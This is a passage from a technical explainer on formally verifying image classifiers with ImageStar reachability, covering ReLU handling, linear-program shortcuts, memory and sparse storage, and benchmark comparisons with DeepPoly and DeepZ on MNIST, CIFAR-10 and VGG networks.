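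Building these rows takes no new LPs because the formulas work with estimated ranges, but using the rows does require new LPs because the quick range estimate ignores constraints that link variables. In the stride 1 example, that estimate would still give −3 to 3 for β₁ − β₂. Joint constraints from PRIMA or WraAct would also fit in the predicate, but they could add far more rows. Xiao and colleagues note in the MaxLin paper that the number of such constraints can grow exponentially in the worst case.

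## ReLU layers, linear programs and the final robustness check

An ImageStar can pass through a ReLU layer by splitting or by over-approximation, as with max pooling. Both methods require finding the values that can change sign, and in a large network this step takes most of the computation.

### A small network up to its ReLU layer

The 4 × 4 set in this example has the value 4 + α in row 1, column 2, where −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. The convolution and batch normalization from the earlier examples turn it into a channel with the rows (1.5α − 0.5, −2) and (−0.5, −3.5). If the convolutional layer also has a second kernel, with a 1 in its top right corner, zeros elsewhere and a bias of −4, and batch normalization leaves this second channel unchanged, the channel has the rows (α, −2) and (−1, −2).

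Six of the eight values are always negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. The other two, 1.5α − 0.5 and α, are ambiguous, meaning positive for some images in the set and negative for others.

Exact analysis goes through the ambiguous values one at a time. The first one changes sign at α = 1/3, so the set splits there. The piece with α ≥ 1/3 keeps the value 1.5α − 0.5, and the piece with α ≤ 1/3 gets a zero at that position in the anchor and in the generator. (Tran and colleagues use the value −1 + α as their example and misprint the condition for the positive piece as α ≤ 1. It should be α ≥ 1.)

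The second value changes sign at α = 0. Splitting both pieces there gives four, but one is empty because α cannot be both above 1/3 and below 0. The other three cover α from −2 to 0, from 0 to 1/3, and from 1/3 to 2.

Each split adds one constraint and no variables. As with max pooling, the number of pieces stays low when there is only one predicate variable. N ambiguous values then give at most N + 1 pieces instead of 2ᴺ, after the program removes the empty ones.

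Over-approximation keeps one set. For an ambiguous value x with range l to u, it adds a variable β to stand for the ReLU's output, with three constraints:

β ≥ 0,

β ≥ x,

β ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The value 1.5α − 0.5 ranges from −3.5 to 2.5, so its variable β₁ satisfies β₁ ≥ 0, β₁ ≥ 1.5α − 0.5 and β₁ ≤ 0.625α + 1.25. The variable β₂ for the second value satisfies β₂ ≥ 0, β₂ ≥ α and β₂ ≤ 0.5α + 1.

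On a plot of β against x, the true output follows a bent line, and the three constraints enclose it in a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains it. For β₁, the triangle's area is 4.375. DeepPoly keeps only one lower constraint, here β ≥ 0, which gives a larger triangle with an area of 7.5. DeepZ uses zonotopes, which cannot represent a triangle, so it encloses the line in a parallelogram with an area of 8.75. Both DeepPoly and DeepZ can compute ranges without LPs, but computing them with the tighter triangle requires LPs.

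### Why the search for ambiguous values takes so long

As with max pooling, solving two LPs for every value would take too long. VGG19 has 18 ReLU layers with 14.9 million values in total, so at 0.01 seconds per LP, computing their exact ranges would take almost three and a half days.

This figure assumes that every LP takes equally long. Tran and colleagues note in their paper on ordinary star sets that LPs take longer in later layers because the set has more constraints by then.

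NNV therefore computes the quick estimate first and skips the LP for any value whose estimated range lies entirely on one side of zero. In the small network, six of the eight values need no LP.

The filter is very effective on small input sets. Tran and colleagues report that over-approximate analysis of VGG19 on one DeepFool segment took 72 seconds. At 0.01 seconds per LP, at most 7,200 LPs could be solved in that time, so the quick estimate must have been enough for nearly all of the 14.9 million values. With larger input sets, more of the estimated ranges include zero, so more LPs are needed.

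### The zonotope pre-filter

*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this kind of filtering saves in exact analysis. The tests used the 45 fully connected networks of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The tests covered four properties on every network, for a total of 180 problems, each with a time limit of ten minutes.

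Their program stores a zonotope alongside each star set. The zonotope has the same anchor and generators, but replaces the full predicate with a lower and an upper bound on each variable. Computing a range from it takes a few sums, as in the quick estimate. The program solves LPs only if the zonotope's range includes zero.

A second shortcut often avoids one of the two remaining LPs. The program keeps one known point of the set and checks the sign of the value there. For example, at α = 0 the value 1.5α − 0.5 is −0.5, so the set contains negative values and the program needs only the maximum. If the maximum is positive, the value is ambiguous. Otherwise, the ReLU always outputs zero.

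With both shortcuts, the program solved about 145 of the 180 problems, up from about 120. Neither shortcut changes the result of the analysis, because the zonotope contains the star set and can only rule out splits that the LPs would also rule out. The program just has to store and update a little more data.

The zonotope gets looser as splits accumulate because it cannot include the constraints they add. In the small network, the zonotope for the piece with α ≥ 1/3 still has α ranging from −2 to 2. The zonotope alone therefore does not determine the sign of the second value, α, and the program has to solve an LP to establish that it is always positive in this piece.

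Bak and colleagues reduce this loss by tightening the variables' bounds after each split. Their simpler version uses only the newest constraint and needs no LP. Here it raises the lower bound on α to 1/3, which settles the second value. A more accurate version finds the tightest bounds by solving two LPs per variable, but on these networks the extra LPs took more time than they saved. Bak and colleagues expect both versions to slow down as the number of inputs grows, which matters for images, where hundreds of pixel values may vary.

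With these changes combined, the finished program took 88 seconds on one problem where NNV took 12,576, though both explored 338,600 pieces. Part of that difference comes from other changes to the software, including the use of 12 threads.

Over-approximation did not help much on the same networks. NNV's single-set method proved only 68 of the 180 problems, and exact analysis also solved all of those quickly. The largest gap in running time was between 3.1 seconds for exact analysis and 1.2 seconds for over-approximation. Exact analysis often stays manageable with five inputs, but an image set with many free pixel values can split far more often, so over-approximation is more useful there.

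### Solving only a share of the LPs

*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for networks that label every pixel of an image separately. The user chooses what percentage of the LPs to solve. For values without an LP, the program uses the estimated range as if it were exact.

The `relaxFactor` setting controls how many of the LPs NNV solves. According to VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, NNV solves all of them when the factor is 0 and none when it is 1. For factors in between, it solves them for a fraction of the values.

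Unlike the pre-filter, this method loses accuracy. Suppose the small network has a second ReLU layer, and one of its inputs is 1 + β₁ − β₂. The bounds 0 ≤ β₁ ≤ 2.5 and 0 ≤ β₂ ≤ 2 give an estimated range of −1 to 3.5. Solving two LPs with the constraints that link both variables to α narrows the range to −1/6 to 2.25. The triangle for this ReLU then has an area of 0.19, compared with 1.75 for the estimated range.

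A range that is too wide can also make a value look ambiguous when it is not. The program then adds a predicate variable, a generator and three constraints that solving an LP would have avoided, and every later layer must process them. Skipping LPs in one layer can therefore make the LPs in the next layer larger. Proofs of robustness remain valid, but more results may be "unknown".

Tran and colleagues found that relaxation significantly reduces verification time when ReLU layers take up most of that time. VeriVITAL uses a relaxation factor of 0.5 in its example of a network that labels each pixel, but warns that even relaxed analysis may be infeasible for large networks that label street scenes. For those networks, it recommends a statistical method whose guarantees hold with a certain probability rather than for every image in the set.

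### Memory

Over-approximation adds generators that are each as large as the layer's whole output, about 25 MB in VGG19's first ReLU layer. The 2.4 GB array in the earlier example comes from 100 ambiguous values in that layer.

One hundred ambiguous values are about 0.003% of the layer's 3.2 million. If 1% were ambiguous, the generators would take roughly 800 GB. Tran and colleagues warn that splits in the first few convolutional layers can exhaust a computer's memory because the arrays are largest there.

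Sparse formats can store a new generator in much less space, but the next convolution spreads its single 1 over neighbouring positions. VGG19's second convolutional layer has 3 × 3 kernels and 64 output channels, so it can turn one nonzero entry into 576.

Exact analysis adds no generators, but it must store more sets. A set with one generator and 100 ambiguous values in this layer could split into 101 pieces, each with its own anchor and generator. Together they would take about 5 GB, twice as much as the single over-approximate set.

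The program can follow one piece to the end of the network before it returns to the others, so it does not have to hold all the pieces in memory at once. Bak and colleagues found that the program also solved more problems within ten minutes this way, about 120 compared with 90 when it took all the pieces through each layer together. The gain came mainly from unsafe networks, where the program could stop as soon as one piece reached a violation.

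### Parallel processing

Once a set has split, the pieces can be analyzed independently, so different processor cores can handle them at the same time. In one of the ACAS Xu tests that Tran and colleagues ran with ordinary star sets, exact analysis took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten, close to the ideal tenfold speed-up.

More cores do not help when the number of pieces grows exponentially. Tran and colleagues also analysed a fully connected MNIST classifier with only 140 neurons, letting every pixel of one digit change independently. Exact analysis proved robustness for changes of up to 0.0058 on normalised pixel values, and over-approximation proved it for changes up to 0.0048. Beyond 0.0058, the exact method produced so many sets that the computer ran out of memory. On the four larger networks in the test, the exact method reached the one-hour time limit without a result.

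Over-approximation processes only one set, but the LPs for different values in a layer can run in parallel. Stuart (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation*, reports that running ReLU over-approximation in parallel on a 32-core processor and the array operations on a graphics card made the analysis about ten times as fast. The test network marks kidneys in medical scans.

### The final check

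Suppose the small network ends with a fully connected layer for three classes. Write z₁ and z₂ for the ReLU outputs that come from 1.5α − 0.5 and α, and let the scores be

class 1: 1 + z₁ + z₂,

class 2: 2z₂,

class 3: z₁.

Class 1 is the correct label.

For each rival, the program minimises the correct score minus the rival's score over the output set. Let c be the anchor of the output set and v₁, …, vₘ its generators, and write c[i] for the entry that belongs to class i. The lead of the correct class y over class i is then

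c[y] − c[i] + α₁(v₁[y] − v₁[i]) + … + αₘ(vₘ[y] − vₘ[i]).

The correct class's score minus a rival's is linear in the predicate variables, so one linear program finds its minimum subject to Cα ≤ d. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the network is robust. Exact analysis repeats this check for each piece of the output set, and every piece must pass.

The lead over class 3 is 1 + z₂, which is never below 1. The lead over class 2 is 1 + z₁ − z₂:

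| Range of α | z₁ | z₂ | Lead over class 2 | Smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 to 1/3 | 0 | α | 1 − α | 2/3 |
| 1/3 to 2 | 1.5α − 0.5 | α | 0.5 + 0.5α | 2/3 |

The correct class always leads by at least 2/3, so the network is robust.

A simpler check compares the range of each score but ignores how the scores vary together. Class 1's score ranges from 1 to 5.5 and class 3's from 0 to 2.5. These ranges overlap, although class 3's score reaches 2.5 only at α = 2, where class 1's score is 5.5.

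*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) still compares ranges. It looks for pixels that can change without making a network confuse one label with a particular dangerous one, such as a stop sign with a 60 km/h sign. It requires the lowest score of the true class to exceed the highest score of the dangerous one. This condition is safe but stricter than necessary, so the search may find fewer pixels than the network could tolerate changes to.

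The final check usually takes a small share of the total time. A classifier with ten labels needs nine LPs per output set, and a VGG network with 1,000 labels needs 999, which take about ten seconds at 0.01 seconds each. In the ACAS Xu tests by Tran and colleagues, computing the output sets took about 95% of the time on average. The verifier can reuse those sets to check other properties for the same inputs.

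NNV's documentation describes an equivalent check. It adds the violation condition to the predicate, here that a rival class scores at least as high as the correct one, and tests whether any values of the variables satisfy all the constraints. The verification competition's robustness problems take the same form. Ladner and colleagues explain that each problem describes the outputs in which another class wins, and that a tool proves robustness by showing that no allowed input produces such an output.

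### From a wrong score back to an image

Exact analysis can describe every image that the network mislabels because the predicate variables keep their original meaning. It adds the condition for a wrong label to each output piece's predicate, then combines the resulting predicate with the original anchor and generators.

For example, lowering the constant in class 1's score from 1 to 0.2 changes its lead over class 2 in the three pieces to 0.2, 0.2 − α and 0.5α − 0.3. The lead stays positive in the first piece, but it is zero or negative in the second for α from 0.2 to 1/3 and in the third for α from 1/3 to 0.6.

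The counterexamples are therefore the images whose value in row 1, column 2 lies between 4.2 and 4.6 (the two classes tie at exactly 4.2 and 4.6). At 4.4, class 1 scores 0.7 and class 2 scores 0.8. No whole number lies between 4.2 and 4.6, so a classifier that receives only images with whole-number values would never make this mistake.

On one ACAS Xu network, Tran and colleagues found that 60 of the 421 output sets violated a property, and they constructed the complete set of inputs that caused the violations in about one second. The method also works on large image classifiers. When they analysed VGG19 on a photograph of a bell pepper, starting 98% of the way to a DeepFool attack, exact analysis returned "not robust", and they show an image from that analysis that the network labels as a strawberry.

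Over-approximation returned "unknown" for the same photograph and 98% starting point. A violation in an over-approximate set may be spurious, because the β variables can take values that the network never computes. With the constant back at 1, the small network is robust, but the LP minimum of 1 + β₁ − β₂ is −1/6, at α = 1/3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 7/6. For the image with α = 1/3, the second ReLU actually outputs 1/3, and class 1 leads by 2/3.

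The program can test such a candidate by keeping the α's, building the image and running it through the network. If the network mislabels the image, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, the violation at that point is spurious. Another image in the set might still be a counterexample, so the result remains "unknown".

When a counterexample turns out to be spurious, the method in Link's bachelor's thesis at RWTH Aachen replaces over-approximations with exact computation step by step. In the small network, one such step is enough. Splitting only the second ReLU at α = 0 gives two pieces. The lead over class 2 is 1 + β₁ in the first piece, which is at least 1, and 1 + β₁ − α in the second, which is at least 2/3. The proof therefore succeeds with two pieces, while full exact analysis needs three.

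## Tests of 2020 on MNIST, CIFAR-10, VGG16 and VGG19

The first tests of ImageStars used MNIST digits, small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and the large photographs that VGG16 and VGG19 classify. Tran and colleagues ran them on a desktop computer with 63 GB of memory. They used over-approximation in every test, and also used exact analysis on one photograph for the VGG networks.

### MNIST digits

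Tran and colleagues trained a small, a medium and a large convolutional network, with accuracies of 98%, 99.7% and 99.9%. They chose 100 digits that the networks classified correctly and applied the darkening attack described earlier. The threshold d (250, 245 or 240) sets how many pixel values the attack darkens, and δ (0.005, 0.01 or 0.015) sets how far each darkened value can vary. This gives nine settings per network.

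They compared ImageStars with DeepPoly. The table shows the mildest and the harshest setting for each network.

| Network | d | δ | Proved by ImageStar | Proved by DeepPoly | ImageStar time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 0.005 | 87% | 86% | 16 s | 11 s |
| Small | 240 | 0.015 | 71% | 65% | 119 s | 54 s |
| Medium | 250 | 0.005 | 99% | 86% | 52 s | 214 s |
| Medium | 240 | 0.015 | 88% | 38% | 2,462 s | 3,148 s |
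| Large | 250 | 0.005 | 99% | 90% | 67 s | 917 s |
| Large | 240 | 0.015 | 99% | out of memory | 1,523 s | – |

The times seem to be totals for all 100 digits, because one digit took only 0.74 seconds on the small network with a larger δ.

On the small network, DeepPoly was faster than ImageStars in all nine settings and proved only one to seven fewer digits robust. On the medium network, ImageStars were faster in every setting and proved 13 to 50 more digits robust. On the large network, DeepPoly ran out of memory in four settings. In the other five, ImageStars were on average 16.65 times as fast and proved 9 to 25 more digits robust.

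DeepPoly's share also fell much faster as the sets grew. On the medium network with d = 240, raising δ from 0.005 to 0.015 cut its share from 69% to 38%, while the ImageStar share fell only from 90% to 88%. However, the ImageStar running time rose from 103 to 2,462 seconds.

The missing proofs may be due to the network's own errors rather than failures of the method. On the small network with d = 250, ImageStars proved 87 of the 100 digits at all three values of δ. As δ shrinks, each set shrinks towards a single darkened image, which leaves less room for over-approximation error. If that error were preventing proofs, a smaller δ should have produced more of them. The network therefore probably mislabels most of the other 13 digits once the attack has darkened them. This remains a guess, because Tran and colleagues report no counterexamples for these networks.

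It also explains why the share on the large network goes from 99% to 100% and back to 99% as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold forces more values to be dark, which gives a different set of images rather than a larger one, and some of these may be easier for the network to classify.

The sets are quite small. With δ = 0.005, a white value of 255 ends up between 0 and 1.275, so the only whole numbers it can take are 0 and 1. A digit with 15 attacked values then has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 whole-number versions, and a computer could test them all. With 25 attacked values and δ = 0.015, each value can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gives about 10¹⁵ versions. That is too many to test, but a proof about the whole set covers them all.

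### The baselines inside NNV

Tran and colleagues re-implemented DeepPoly and the zonotope method of DeepZ inside NNV, rather than running the original DeepPoly on these networks. All three methods therefore run in the same MATLAB program on the same sets, which makes the comparison convenient, but a weak re-implementation would make ImageStars look better than they are.

The zonotope results suggest that this happened. NNV's zonotope method did not prove robustness in any of the tests. For one image of a 0, with d = 250 and δ = 0.05, it gave score ranges that spanned hundreds of units, while the ranges from DeepPoly and ImageStars stayed within about 8 of zero. It also took 93 seconds, compared with 0.3 for DeepPoly and 0.74 for ImageStars.

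Tran and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the many new variables that the zonotope method introduces. But DeepZ, introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), adds one variable for each ambiguous ReLU value, as does the ImageStar method. A zonotope can end up with more variables because its looser ranges make more values look ambiguous in later layers, but this alone probably could not turn a fraction of a second into 93 seconds.

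Other results point the other way on speed:

- In their paper on the NNV toolbox, also from 2020, Tran and colleagues call the zonotope method "very fast and scalable", though imprecise. On one property of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, it took 3 seconds in total and over-approximate star sets took 52. It proved the property for only 2 networks, against 29 for star sets.
- The original DeepZ averaged at most 2 seconds per image on small convolutional MNIST networks with about 3,600 hidden units, even though every pixel value could change. On a network with 88,500 units it proved 97% of the tested images robust for changes of up to 0.1, in 133 seconds on average.
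- Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced DeepPoly, found DeepZ to be the faster of the two on convolutional networks. On the 88,500-unit network, DeepPoly also proved 97% but took 400 seconds. They explain that each output of a convolution depends on few inputs, and that zonotopes exploit this better.

These figures are not directly comparable with NNV's. The two large-network results come from a network trained with DiffAI, a method that uses zonotopes during training, and DeepZ's test networks had no max pooling layers. The original convolutional tests ran on a computer with 14 cores and 512 GB of memory, so DeepPoly's memory errors in the 2020 tests may be due as much to the 63 GB desktop as to the re-implementation. Still, the zonotope method was 300 times slower than DeepPoly in the 2020 tests, even though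 the original zonotope tool was the faster of the two.

The finding that ImageStars prove a higher share of cases than DeepPoly is easier to believe than the speed-up, because ImageStars enclose each ambiguous ReLU value more tightly regardless of implementation. Running times depend much more on the code. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, GPUPoly, a later version of DeepPoly for graphics cards, is as precise as the original and significantly faster on most networks.

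### The original DeepZ on CIFAR-10

The extended version of the ImageStar paper includes one comparison with an original tool. Tran and colleagues ran DeepZ in ERAN, its developers' own verifier, on a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two max pooling layers. They chose this network because it was the only CIFAR-10 network supplied with ERAN that had max pooling. It classified only 48 of the 100 test images correctly, and the comparison used those 48.

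The attack was the version that brightens pixel values already close to white, where a larger δ adds generators.

| δ | Proved by ImageStar | Proved by DeepZ | ImageStar time | DeepZ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 78 s | 115 s |
| 0.008 | 47 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 155 s | 122 s |
| 0.01 | 47 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 154 s | 123 s |
| 0.012 | 46 of 48 | 44 of 48 | 454 s | 130 s |
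| 0.015 | 46 of 48 | 44 of 48 | 468 s | 129 s |

Here ImageStars verify at most two more images than DeepZ, and at every δ above the smallest they take longer, up to 3.6 times as long. Tran and colleagues attribute the extra time to solving linear programs (LPs), which DeepZ does not do. They announced a version that would skip some of these LPs, and the relaxation factor described earlier does so.

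This small test is more informative about the two methods than the MNIST tables are. The original DeepZ proved at least 44 of 48 images robust on a network with max pooling, for changes of up to 1.5% of the brightness scale. The re-implemented zonotope method proved no images robust on MNIST, where the attacked values varied over similarly narrow ranges. The networks and attacks differ, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

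A later comparison is less favourable still. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) presents a different exact method and tests it against NNV, DeepZ and DeepPoly on a CIFAR-10 network. In each of 100 images, one sensitive pixel could change by up to ε. For ε = 0.01, the new method found 78 images robust and 22 not robust. The over-approximate methods can be judged against that count:

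- DeepZ proved 76 of the 78, in 1,552 seconds.
- DeepPoly proved 75, in about 76,000 seconds.
- Over-approximate ImageStars proved 66, in 2,303 seconds.

Exact ImageStar analysis proved 77 images robust and found all 22 that were not, but took 27,335 seconds, about five times as long as the new method. The order of the over-approximate methods is surprising, because on a ReLU layer the ImageStar triangle lies inside the DeepZ parallelogram. One possible cause is NNV's constant upper bound for max pooling. ImageStars were still much faster than DeepPoly, as in 2020.

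### VGG16 and VGG19 on 20 photographs

VGG16 and VGG19 each have more than 100 million parameters, far more than most verifiers of the time could handle. Tran and colleagues used 20 photographs of bell peppers to build the tiny DeepFool segments described earlier. Each segment starts 96%, 97% or 98% of the way from the photograph to the attack image, with a δ of 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷.

Over-approximate ImageStars proved 17 of the 20 photographs robust for VGG16 in all six settings. For VGG19 they proved all 20 at 96% and 97%, and 19 at 98%. DeepPoly's results were identical. ImageStars took 314 to 340 seconds per setting, and DeepPoly took nearly the same time except in two settings, where it took 469 and 885 seconds. The test cannot show which method is more precise, because sets this small leave almost nothing to over-approximate.

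### Why exact analysis was possible on such large networks

Each of these input sets has one predicate variable, regardless of the number of pixels in the photograph. As shown earlier, having only one variable keeps the number of pieces from growing exponentially with the number of ambiguous values in a layer.

The segments are also so short that very few values change sign within them. In Tran and colleagues' plot of exact analyses for δ between 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷, the number of ImageStars stays at or below about 35, which a computer can easily store.

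Longer stretches would take too long to compute, however. For one photograph, covering the stretch from 97% to 98% of the way to the attack would take 50,000 of the longer segments, or about 35 days of computation at one minute each.

### Exact against approximate runs

Tran and colleagues ran both methods from six starting points on a single bell pepper photograph. VGG16 was robust in all twelve cases. Exact analysis took 64 to 68 seconds and over-approximation took 59 to 61. Since neither δ nor the method changed the running time much, most of it was probably spent on fixed work, such as estimating ranges, with hardly any splitting.

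VGG19 gave more varied results:

| Start of segment | δ | Exact analysis | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10⁻⁷ | robust, 234 s | robust, 72 s |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | robust, 1,770 s | robust, 197 s |
| 80% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | robust, 175 s | robust, 201 s |
| 97% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | robust, 122 s | robust, 107 s |
| 98% | 10⁻⁷ | not robust, 68 s | unknown, 64 s |
| 98% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | not robust, 205 s | unknown, 107 s |

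Exact analysis took up to nine times as long as over-approximation, but it was slightly faster when the segment started 80% of the way to the attack. The slowest run started halfway to the attack, far from any misclassification. The running time of exact analysis depends on how many values change sign within the segment, which has little to do with how close the label is to changing.

From 98% onwards, exact analysis returned "not robust" with a counterexample, while over-approximation could only return "unknown". Tran and colleagues present this as the main advantage of the exact method. The advantage is real in general, but these cases did not require exact analysis. In their plot of the output set for the counterexample, the strawberry score is about 6.2813 and the bell pepper score about 6.2720, and both vary by less than a millionth. The strawberry score is higher for every image in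 the segment, so running the network once on any of them would have revealed the misclassification.

The robust cases have similarly wide margins. At 95% of the way with δ = 2 × 10⁻⁷, bell pepper scores about 6.3295 and strawberry, the next highest class plotted, about 6.2201. This difference of 0.109 is roughly 100,000 times the variation in the two scores within the segment. Rounding can matter as much as that variation, but it is too small to change which of the two classes scores higher.

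The VGG tests show that the method can pass a set of images through every layer of a 19-layer network, without approximation, on a desktop computer.

### Time by layer type

Tran and colleagues also measured how long each type of layer took in one VGG19 run that started at 50%.

| Layer type | Number of layers | Time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 16 | 3.5 s | 2% |
| Fully connected | 3 | 2.7 s | 1% |
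| Max pooling | 5 | 113.9 s | 58% |
| ReLU | 18 | 75.6 s | 39% |

They label these figures as a run with δ = 10⁻⁷, but the label may be wrong. The times add up to 195.7 seconds, which is close to the 197 seconds of the over-approximate run with δ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and far from the 72 and 234 seconds of the two runs with δ = 10⁻⁷.

Affine layers take about 3% of the time, which confirms that the ImageStar form suits them. Tran and colleagues attribute the long times for max pooling and ReLU to LPs and conclude that future versions should solve fewer. Max pooling may also be slow because the published algorithm goes through the windows one by one. In MATLAB, a loop over more than a million windows can be slow even if few of them need an LP. This could explain why VGG19's five pooling layers took longer than its ReLU layers, although they have about 1.5 million output values in total, a tenth of the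 number of ReLU inputs.

### Input-set size against network size

Tran and colleagues conclude that the size of the input set affects verification more than anything else, and that earlier work paid too much attention to the size of the network. In the extended version of the paper, they "believe" that all methods scale to large networks only for small input sets, and in the published version they present this as a hypothesis. They expect large sets to cause long running times, high memory use, and over-approximations too loose to prove anything.

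In the MNIST tests, the ImageStar computation time depended more on the strength of the attack than on the size of the network. On the large network, the computation took 23 times as long under the harshest attack as under the mildest. Under the mildest attack, it took only 4 times as long on the large network as on the small one. Under the harshest attack, it took less time on the large network (1,523 seconds) than on the medium one (2,462 seconds).

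*Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* provides stronger evidence, from tests that keep the network the same and change only one pixel. Exact ImageStar analysis settled 99 of 100 images for ε = 0.01, but only 8 for ε = 0.05, where it ran out of memory on a computer with 128 GB. Over-approximation produced 66 proofs for ε = 0.01 and none for ε = 0.05. Results from the paper's own exact method show that the number of output sets grows much faster than the range, which explains the drop. On one image, increasing ε fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10, increased the number of output sets 63-fold, from 42,931 to 2,722,864, and the time from 49 seconds to 49 minutes.

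"Size" here covers the number of predicate variables, the range of each one and the position of the set, all of which affect the running time. Of two VGG19 segments of equal length, the one starting at 50% took 1,770 seconds and the one starting at 97% took 122 seconds.

The 2020 tests also don't show which of the two factors matters more for large networks, because they didn't vary the factors separately. The input sets had 15 to 25 variables on average for the MNIST networks and always had one for the VGG networks. An attack on 15 independent pixel values of a photograph would have shown the effect of network size, but the tests didn't include one.

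Larger images are likely to require much more memory and time. With the same number of channels, each generator takes 64 times as much memory for a 224 × 224 image as for a 28 × 28 one. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that its fast mode, which computes only part of the reachable set, took about 2 seconds per changed pixel on a CIFAR-10 network and about 25 seconds on VGG16.

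The conclusion therefore holds for a given network, where enlarging the input set soon makes the analysis fail. Across networks, the effects of network size and input set size multiply, so a large network can be analyzed only with a small input set. This is a less optimistic reading of the VGG results than the claim that network size matters less than input set size.

### Whether deeper networks are more robust

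Tran and colleagues also suggest that deep networks may be more robust than shallow ones. They proved robustness in fewer cases for the small MNIST network than for the other two, and in fewer cases for VGG16 than for VGG19.

This is weak evidence. The larger MNIST networks were also more accurate, so depth is only one possible explanation. The VGG comparison uses three of 20 photographs, all of the same kind of object. It also measures positions on the line from the original image to a successful attack, and DeepFool computes each attack for a particular network. A network could stay correct for 97% of the way to its own adversarial image and still be more fragile than the other network, if that image were closer to the original.

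*Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* has a similar problem. In its tests, photographs were attacked by changing one pixel after another, and VGG16 needed more changed pixels than a CIFAR-10 network before it made a mistake. The paper suggests two explanations, that VGG16 is deeper and that its images are larger, so each pixel counts for less, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

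## Sparse storage and attacks on thousands of pixel values

The 2020 VGG tests used sets with a single predicate variable. An attack that changes hundreds of pixel values independently needs hundreds of generators, and storing all their entries soon fills a computer's memory.

In StarV, a Python toolbox from 2025, Tran and colleagues use SparseImageStar, an ImageStar that stores only the nonzero entries of its generators. With it they proved VGG16 robust to independent changes in 3,000 pixel values of a photograph, though each change is tiny.

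### Why early generators are mostly zeros

The generator for one changed pixel value has a single nonzero entry. VGG16's first convolutional layer has 64 kernels that each cover 3 × 3 positions, so the changed value affects at most 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 outputs. The layer has 224 × 224 × 64 = 3,211,264 outputs, so more than 99.9% of the generator's entries are still zero after this layer.

A dense array stores those zeros like any other number. In double precision, each generator takes 25.7 MB at this layer, so 200 generators take about 5 GB and 3,000 take about 77 GB. The second convolutional layer's output is the same size, and a program that keeps the layer's input until the output is complete needs both arrays at once. For 3,000 generators, the two arrays take 154 GB, more than the 125.7 GB of memory in the computer that Tran and colleagues used.

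### Two sparse formats

StarV flattens each image into a column and places the columns side by side in a matrix. Each row of the matrix then belongs to one value in the feature map (a layer's output array), and each column of the generator part belongs to one generator. Here is a tiny example with four feature map values and six generators:

```
          v1  v2  v3  v4  v5  v6
value 1    2   0   0   1   0   0
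value 2    0   0   0   0   0   0
value 3    0   5   0   0   3   4
value 4    0   0   6   0   0   0
```

StarV supports two standard formats for such a matrix. The coordinate format (COO), as UXL Foundation's *Sparse storage formats* defines it, lists the row, column and value of every stored entry, in any order:

```
rows      1  1  3  3  3  4
columns   1  4  2  5  6  3
values    2  1  5  3  4  6
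```

The compressed sparse row format (CSR) sorts the entries by row and replaces the list of row numbers with row pointers, which count the entries stored before each row and end with the total:

```
row pointers   0  2  2  5  6
columns        1  4  2  5  6  3
values         2  1  5  3  4  6
```

The pointers for row 3 are 2 and 5, so its entries are the third through fifth in the list. The start and end pointers for row 2 are equal, so it is empty. Storing the matrix takes 24 numbers in dense form, 18 in COO and 17 in CSR.

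CSR takes more space than COO when most rows are empty, because it keeps a pointer for every row. Those pointers let a program go straight to any row. This helps with the quick range estimate for a feature map value, which needs exactly the entries in that value's row. With an unsorted COO list, the program would have to search for them.

Neither format removes zeros automatically. Entries set to zero generally stay in storage, according to TU Delft's programming lesson *Sparse matrices with scipy.sparse*. A ReLU layer sets many rows to zero, so a verifier has to delete those entries or later layers will process them unnecessarily.

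### Convolution on flattened images

Flattening hides which values are neighbours, so StarV recovers their positions with what Tran and colleagues call "indices-shifting". They only outline the method, but the arithmetic is simple.

Suppose an array has w columns and nc channels, and the program numbers its values row by row, with all channels of a position together. The value at row i, column j and channel k then has the index

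((i − 1)w + (j − 1)) × nc + k.

Moving one column to the right adds nc to the index, and moving one row down adds w × nc. A program can therefore find the neighbours of any stored entry by adding or subtracting fixed numbers, without rebuilding the image.

In the 4 × 4 example, the generator's only nonzero entry is in row 1, column 2, so its index is 2. The kernel from the earlier convolution has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0). With a stride of 1, two windows contain the entry, which is at the top right of the first and the top left of the second. The kernel's weight is 1 in both places, so the new generator has two nonzero entries, both equal to 1, in the first and second positions of the top row. The program computes them without processing the other fifteen values in the original generator.

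In the flattened list, the first value of one row comes directly after the last value of the row above, although the two are on opposite sides of the image. A shift must not carry an entry from one side to the other.

StarV then computes convolution and average pooling by multiplying sparse matrices, so it multiplies only pairs of stored entries. In VGG16's first layer, a generator with one nonzero entry takes at most 576 multiplications, compared with about 87 million for an ordinary convolution. Tran and colleagues add that their method does not need to extract features from the input first, which many convolution programs do by copying the values under every window into a separate matrix. That matrix can take several times as much memory as the image.

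### How generators fill in with depth

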